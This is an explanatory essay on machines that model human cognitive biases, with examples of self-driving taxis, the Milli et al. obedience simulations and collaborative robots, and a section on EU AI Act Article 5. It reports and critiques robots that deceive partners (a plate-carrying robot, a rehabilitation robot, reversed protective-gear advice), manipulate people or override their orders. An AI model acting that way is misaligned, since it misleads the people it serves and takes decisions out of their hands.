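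These guarantees cover random error, and a systematic bias can be worse. With random error, the passenger can overcome the taxi's initial estimate by repeating the order. At an error rate of 20%, a second order for the back road lowers the probability that the passenger prefers the motorway to 36%, and the taxi obeys. But suppose that, under the taxi's model, anxious passengers order the back road 80% of the time whichever road they prefer. An order for the back road is then equally likely under both preferences, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of the motorway however often the passenger repeats it. If the model is wrong, the passenger cannot correct it by giving orders. More observation cannot settle the matter by itself either, since behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases.

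A machine may also mistake a reasonable order for an error because its model leaves out the person's reason. Suppose a passenger who usually takes the motorway orders the back road because the motorway is icy. A taxi whose model covers only speed and scenery will treat the order as a slip. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the things people cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore give a machine a long list of reasons a person might have for an order before they give it a list of mistakes the person might make.

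The researchers also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing reasons. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether the model could have explained each one. If the model fails too often, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved results when the model was incomplete and did no lasting harm when it was complete.

The best reply to the objection about deference is that a machine can have a model of human error and still "err on the side of obedience", as Milli and colleagues recommend. Some disobedience is still desirable. In one of their examples, a car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A lock that recognises authorised drivers would prevent the accident without estimating anyone's rationality.

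### Who decides what counts as a mistake

A robot that expects its partner to be cautious helps build the stable tower the partner wants. If the robot instead nudges the partner towards the unstable tower, the partner scores one point more on average but gets nothing four times out of five. Whether the nudge helps the partner depends on whether the caution was a bias or a preference, which research on risk has not settled.

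Correcting a false belief is easier to defend. If the partner thinks the unstable tower stands only one time in ten, it seems worth 10.5 points on average, and choosing the stable tower makes sense. The robot can tell them that the real chance is one in five. If they still want the stable tower, the robot has no further evidence that they are making a mistake.

The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that some people want help with their own biases. The robot could ask before the task whether its partner wants to score as many points as possible on average. If the partner says yes, a later reminder that the unstable tower scores higher on average serves a goal they chose. They might still change their mind when they could take 20 certain points, so they need an easy way to refuse the robot's advice.

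Losey and Sadigh suggest that robots like theirs could help in rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's assistance. A patient may well agree to a robot that makes them do more of the work, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to be misled. The pendulum study did not test a robot that announced it would help less, and if openness works just as well, there is no reason to deceive the patient.

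People should normally make their own decisions about risks that only they bear, but their choices should be limited when others could get hurt. A self-driving taxi should refuse to run a red light because it might hit someone, and it doesn't have to judge its passenger irrational to do so. The company that built the taxi is a poor judge of its passengers' biases if it profits from the answer. For example, a company that earns more from short trips has a reason to treat a passenger's preference for a longer back road as a mistake.

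### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans. The first covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to.

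The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Ordinary loss aversion is not one of these vulnerabilities, but the ban might cover a system that used it against people in serious debt.

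Cognitive biases matter more to the first ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that exploit biases and other weaknesses. It also reports that the ban applies only if a provider or deployer intends to cause significant harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* holds that the ban applies even if nobody intends to manipulate. The second reading fits the Act's wording better, since Article 5 covers effects as well as objectives.

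The ban probably doesn't cover most of the cases described here. The plate-carrying robot deceives its partner, but the partner loses only some effort. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also exempt research on manipulative techniques before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The robot that gives reversed advice about protective gear is closer to a breach. If a rescue team used it and someone took the advice literally, they could walk into danger unprotected. A military version would fall outside the Act.

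A system is prohibited only if all the conditions hold, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them have applied only since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found too little practical experience to judge how well the bans work.

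### Which uses the objections reach

| Use of the bias model | Objections that apply | Does Article 5 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | None directly, though the other uses depend on it | No |
| Adapting | Manipulation, if the machine gains at the person's expense | Rarely |
| Persuading | Manipulation and paternalism | Yes, if it meets every condition |
| Overriding | Deference and paternalism | Rarely, because the machine acts without changing the person's decision |

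A machine that adapts to human biases can harm people without deceiving them. An autonomous car that can identify cautious drivers could turn in front of them and wait for bolder ones, so cautious drivers would have to brake more often. A wrong model of risk attitudes can also cause harm, even if the machine uses it only to predict people's behavior and adapt to it.

A designer might try to limit a machine to the first two uses by having it plan around a fixed prediction of what the person will do. The plate-carrying robot would then have no reason to bring only one plate, because doing so wouldn't change its prediction of how many the person will carry. But a robot in a dense crowd may freeze unless it predicts that people will step aside for it, so it has to plan for some influence on people, and its designers have to decide which kinds to allow. They can easily defend letting a robot inch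 forward to show people where it wants to go, but it is harder to defend letting one pretend that it can carry only one plate.
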